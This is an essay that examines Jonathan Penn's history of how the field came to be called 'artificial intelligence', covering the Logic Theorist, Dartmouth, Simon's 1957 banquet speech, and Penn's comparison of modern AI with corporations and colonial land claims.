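In 1958, Newell and colleagues tried to pre-empt this idea by insisting that their claim about human thinking had nothing directly to do with computers, and that people could have written such programs "if computers had never existed". They had some evidence for this. Selz and de Groot had described thinking in a similar way without a computer. And before the Logic Theorist ran on any machine, family members and students acted it out by hand, each playing one component. A small organisation of people following rules briefly ran the program, but it had already been designed by then, so that organisation cannot have been the source of the design.

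But the three men conceded a good deal when they added in brackets that people could write such programs "now that we have discovered how to do it". Later in the paper they wrote that the computer had provided "a much profounder idea" of what a mechanism needs in order to carry out complex tasks, which is close to what Gigerenzer and Goldstein claim.

In a 2015 essay on implementing bounded rationality, the historian Stephanie Dick argues that when Simon and his colleagues tried to run the program on the JOHNNIAC, they faced constraints quite unlike those on a person doing logic, and developed tools and practices to suit the machine. Simon's theory put the limits of reasoning inside the reasoner's head, but Dick thinks the Logic Theorist shows how hard it is to separate what goes on in the head from the tools a person uses.

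Before its first proof, the Logic Theorist spent about twenty seconds computing descriptions of the axioms, which cut its later computing time by about a third. This was sensible on a slow computer, but in their 1958 paper Newell and colleagues presented it as a counterpart of "preparatory set", the readiness that psychologists observe in people waiting to react to a signal. They also admitted that they had chosen the program's elementary operations largely for convenience, without trying to match each one to an elementary operation of the human mind.

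Memory was also a constant difficulty. Newell's favourite version of the team's programming language was IPL-III, which he called "beautiful", but they had to abandon it because it took up too much space on machines with about 4,000 words of memory. Some of the limits that shaped the Logic Theorist therefore came from the JOHNNIAC rather than from Simon's work on administration.

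## Why did Simon and Newell say "complex information processing", and what does Penn make of the name?

Newell and Simon used their own name for their work in the subtitle of their 1956 paper on the Logic Theorist, "A Complex Information Processing System". The computer industry already used the term "information processing". In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalls that Nathaniel Rochester, who helped him propose the Dartmouth meeting, headed IBM's information processing department. The term also suited Simon, who had been studying how people in organisations handle information, because it could describe an office, a computer or a person solving a puzzle. "Complex" was vaguer. Newell later explained that in the field's first years nobody saw a common structure in its programs, so people just called them highly complex.

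McCarthy's term is slightly older. He and the mathematician Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy hoped that people would write about making computers intelligent. One or two did, but a number wrote only about automata, which are abstract machines. Penn says Shannon also rejected McCarthy's attempt to use the word "intelligence" for the volume. McCarthy then used "artificial intelligence" in his 1955 proposal for Dartmouth. "I had to call it something," he said in 2007. He vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before, but he never managed to trace it.

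McCarthy gave a more pointed reason for the name "artificial intelligence" in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and social scientists. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics because he thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Norbert Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

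This is awkward for Penn, who complains that the standard histories emphasize neurons in their accounts of AI's origins and leave out its social sources. Newell says that cybernetics looked to neurophysiology, while early AI researchers looked to psychology. If Newell is right, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from the people most interested in the nervous system. But others still thought of brains, as McCarthy found when he asked for funding.

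### A few days at Dartmouth

In June 1955, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation sent McCarthy to his colleague Robert Morison, but privately told Morison he was "very doubtful" the foundation should do anything. Morison thought mathematical theories of brain function were still "pre-Newtonian". He urged the organisers to invite two psychologists, Hans-Lukas Teuber and Karl Pribram, to keep the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work". No psychologists came. Morison agreed to a little over half of what McCarthy had asked for, and wrote to him about his "modest gamble" on 30 November 1955.

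McCarthy had heard about workshops run by the Defense Department and thought that a lot of clever people could make substantial progress in one summer. He later called this "very much over optimistic". People came for different periods, some for only a day, and were almost certainly never all there at once. Newell and Simon stayed for only a few days, but McCarthy considered them the furthest ahead. He took the idea of list processing from them but disliked their programming language, and later designed his own, Lisp. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that Newell claimed at the meeting to have solved many of the problems the others were still considering.

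It is unclear what the two men had to show. Penn writes that printouts of the Logic Theorist in operation "turned heads" at the meeting. But Minsky wrote of the team's "inspiring progress" on 4 July 1956, and the earliest date anyone gives for the program's first machine proof is 9 August. Minsky must therefore have been impressed by the design and by proofs that people had worked out by hand. Any printouts from before August probably showed only parts of the program running.

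Ray Solomonoff's remark that the Logic Theorist solved "the demo to sponsor problem" is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the essay, Penn says it comes from a participant's "notes from the Dartmouth conference", but in the article he cites notes that Solomonoff wrote in 2005, almost fifty years after the conference. Penn adds that the demonstration was essential because the Rockefeller Foundation had doubts about the field. But Morison had promised the money two weeks before Simon first simulated the program by hand, so the program cannot have won the grant. It may have reassured the foundation afterwards or helped with later sponsors.

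### Three explanations of their resistance

According to Penn, Simon and Newell resisted McCarthy's term over credit, because their results at RAND had lent support to the abstract theories of McCarthy, Minsky and others. This is plausible, since they had a program when most of the others had only proposals, and few people in that position would want to use somebody else's name for their work. But Penn's article cites no source for this motive.

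Simon explained the choice in a footnote to *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), in a chapter that began as a 1968 lecture at MIT. His dictionary listed "sham", "pretended" and "trumped up" among the synonyms of "artificial". He wrote that his group had preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes", but found that "simulate" was no better, because the dictionary defined it as having the appearance of something without the reality. He does not mention credit. He also mistakenly thought that somebody at MIT had coined "artificial intelligence".

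McCarthy's review suggests another reason. He writes that the Dartmouth organisers were interested in human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, and that Newell and Simon were the only participants who studied it. On his account, AI began as a branch of computer science, and Newell and Simon worked in both AI and psychology. McCarthy was irritated with sociologists when he wrote this, and was describing his own side's intentions from memory. Still, his explanation fits Simon's footnote well, because "simulation of cognitive processes" is a name for psychology. The difference in aims probably mattered at least as much as credit.

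Simon and Newell can't have chosen the name out of modesty. In January 1956, Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas, although the program still existed only on paper.

### The banquet speech in Pittsburgh

Simon made equally large claims in the 1957 talk that Penn relies on. He gave it on 14 November at a banquet in Pittsburgh, during a national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, according to the abstract of Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Penn identifies the audience correctly in his article, but in his essay he wrongly places the talk in London. Simon gave the talk, but he and Newell had worked out its content together.

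Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's idea of the division of labor led to the digital computer* (2019) reproduces the passage on Adam Smith. Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables for a French government committee, including the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 200,000. Even with three or four experienced helpers, he could not expect to live long enough to finish. Outside a bookshop he saw a copy of *The Wealth of Nations*, opened it at random and found Smith's account of the division of labor in a pin factory. He decided to manufacture logarithms like pins, and set up two workshops that did the same calculations separately to check each other. This gave Charles Babbage the idea that machines could replace the clerks.

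Simon told the story partly as a joke. He said he liked it because it gave "underdogs like myself", who had trained in "soft" subjects such as economics and political science, something to point to when the achievements of the natural sciences became too embarrassing. Penn leaves out this introduction and quotes only the punchline that the real inventor of the computer was Smith. Penn also writes that Simon described the contributions of weavers, economists and others as a "debt" that remained to be repaid. In the passage, Simon says only that the computer's developers "owed a debt also" to the French weavers and mechanics behind the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards.

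Another part of the speech supports Penn better. Conversable Economist's *1957: When machines that think, learn, and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with known methods, from ill-structured ones, such as wording the rules on sick leave or judging how good a school system is, which has no exact measure. He said that most of the important decisions in organisations were closer to the ill-structured kind, and that operations research had so far done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the board of directors. He offered heuristic programs as the way to solve the board's problems, and the Logic Theorist was the example he described most fully. So he and Newell did see their work as a future tool of management.

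Simon and Newell published the same work as psychology in the same year. In that version, they and Shaw traced it to Otto Selz and Adriaan de Groot and did not mention Smith. The banquet speech is good evidence that Simon and Newell were happy to be operations researchers, but they evidently thought they were psychologists too, so neither version should be dismissed as salesmanship. Even at the banquet, Simon predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements". He also predicted that by then a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued.

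At least one prominent operations researcher, the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman, objected to Simon and Newell's forecasts, though he may have had no objection to heuristic programs as operations research. In his letter *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) summarised his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

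### How the other name won

By the late 1950s Simon and Newell were using "artificial intelligence", "heuristic programming" and "complex information processing" interchangeably. Penn finds "no clear reason" for this except that McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence", had caught on at MIT and elsewhere. Simon's footnote largely supports this explanation. He wrote that the term seemed "here to stay" and that it might be easier to cleanse the phrase than to get rid of it.

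Later developments help to explain why the change of name lasted, but not why it began in the 1950s. Newell writes that by 1965 it had become clear that the main programs all used heuristic search, so "complex" no longer described what they had in common. Penn cites the sociologist James Fleck, who attributed the four founders' lasting influence to their hold on American military funding after 1963. The growth of journals and conferences under the new name also helped it last. Simon had put the topic of ill-structured problems to the operations researchers in 1957. When he returned to it in Simon (1973), he published in a journal called *Artificial Intelligence* and wrote about what "artificial intelligence systems" could solve.

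Simon did try to cleanse the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he used "artificial" for anything that people make and adapt to a purpose, such as a clock, a ploughed field or a firm. In the preface to the second edition, he says he first encountered the problem of how to study such things scientifically while researching administration. For Simon, the word "artificial" came to connect AI with administration, though few other people would have read it that way.

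In his thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, Penn argues that Minsky's 1961 survey, "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", did much to obscure the connection while setting the field's research agenda for two decades. Minsky sorted the work under search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and a reader who learns about a technique under "search" does not find out that somebody developed it with managers in mind. But most technical surveys leave out where ideas came from, and this one kept a sign of the connection. Minsky called his subject "heuristic programming" as well as AI, and Newell says that this name partly reflected the field's links with linear programming and dynamic programming, which are both techniques of operations research.

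Haigh gives Penn better support. He describes AI as a "brand" that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. In 1968, a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a route-finding method for a robot called Shakey, and its three inventors became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had already devised a closely related method outside AI. George Dantzig's linear programming, a central technique of operations research, was never labelled AI either, although it was useful for problems too complex to search in full. Haigh concludes that whether work counted as AI could depend more on branding, institutions and accident than on any relationship to thinking. This is close to Penn's view that presenting AI as a science of the mind was "a decision".

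### Does today's AI think like a corporation?

In the 2018 essay, Penn moves from the Logic Theorist to current systems, many of which he says mimic "the less imaginative minds of bureaucratic institutions" more than they mimic human thinking. Even complete proof of where the Logic Theorist came from would not establish this, because it is a claim about how systems work now.

People wrote the Logic Theorist's rules by hand, so they could bring ideas from *Administrative Behavior* into the program. Developers of a large language model instead write a training procedure that adjusts a huge number of values until the model predicts human text well. Nobody writes rules such as substitution or detachment into the model. Haigh calls the shift to neural networks that train themselves on large datasets a "profound break" from earlier approaches. This shift removes the most direct way for Simon's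 theory to influence current systems.

In the 2023 article, Penn also points to Rosenblatt's debt to Hayek and to overlaps with economics in the history of the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If he is right, learned models have roots in economics that are separate from Simon's theory of administration. Making an error as small as possible is closer to the maximising that Simon attacked than to his own idea of stopping at "good enough".

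The slogan is easier to defend as a description of how companies use and shape AI, and that defense doesn't depend on what Simon did in 1955. Penn quotes the political scientist David Runciman, who calls corporations "another form of artificial thinking-machine" because people design them to take decisions for themselves. Nobody went to jail after the 2010 BP oil spill, which killed eleven people, and Runciman fears that AI will give people similar ways to escape blame. One could add that companies pay people to rate their models' answers. A rater who marks an answer down to follow the company's guidelines is accepting a decision premise in Simon's sense, and training carries her judgment into the model.

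In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make a similar comparison but no claim about origins. They borrow Simon's phrase "artificial systems of human society" for arrangements that process information so that many people can coordinate. A market price condenses what buyers and sellers know about a product into one number, and a government office condenses a person's life into the boxes on a form. Both lose detail, sometimes dangerously. Before the 2008 crash, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Farrell and colleagues think a large model condenses what people have written in a similar way, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

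CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also groups machines, bureaucracies and markets together, because all three reduce the world to narrow inputs and look for patterns in them. It adds that they get their information differently: bureaucracies have mostly ordered people to supply it, markets have tempted people to supply it, and machines simulate it or scavenge for it.

These comparisons avoid Penn's difficulty with learned models because they concern what a system does with information, regardless of how it was built. They also conflict with his slogan, because Farrell and colleagues hold that neither large models nor corporations think. They consider it a mistake to regard large models as intelligent agents, and compare it to the habit of treating states and markets as if they were people.

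Both accounts now underrate what the models can do. Penn wrote in 2018 that machine-learning techniques often achieve speed and scale at the expense of "human-level originality". But in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. That is original mathematics, and it is hard to describe as a summary of what people had already written.

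### Animo nullius

Penn's 2023 argument is more about what companies gain from the name than about how AI works. European empires used *terra nullius* to justify taking land, and Penn thinks technology companies do something similar with writing, pictures and other common knowledge online. They collect what people have made, train a model on it, and describe the result in terms of minds, such as "intelligence" or "learning". The output then seems to come from a scientific discovery, and the people whose work went into it are overlooked. Penn calls this use of metaphor *animo nullius*.

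Penn's best example is a lawsuit that Sarah Silverman and two other authors brought against OpenAI in July 2023. They argued that a language model's output relies entirely on the material in its training data. OpenAI replied in August that ChatGPT's abilities reflected "a legitimate scientific advancement in the field of artificial intelligence", a field which seeks to "simulate human reasoning and inference". OpenAI used the field's scientific standing to answer a complaint about taking people's work, as we would expect from Penn's theory. But one sentence in a legal filing doesn't show that such language persuades judges, and Penn calls the colonial parallels at the end of his article "conjectural".

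The parallel with land is also imperfect. A settler who takes a field deprives its owner of it, while a company that copies a book leaves the author with the book but may take away income and control. Penn partly allows for this by drawing on Kean Birch, who studies how companies turn things into assets. Birch points out that nobody can tell you how to wear a coat you have bought, but sellers of music or data can keep controlling how you use it. Farrell and colleagues have much the same worry without the colonial comparison. They expect conflict between people who produce information and the owners of systems that distribute it, because each side gains when the other's contribution is cheap.

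Penn's argument about metaphor therefore does not depend on his history of the Logic Theorist, since a company could use the word "intelligence" in the same way even if Simon had never studied an office. Calling the field "complex information processing" probably would not have prevented this either. The name sounds less like a mind and would be less useful to a lawyer, but Simon and Newell preferred it in the 1950s, and Simon still told the banquet in Pittsburgh that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create".
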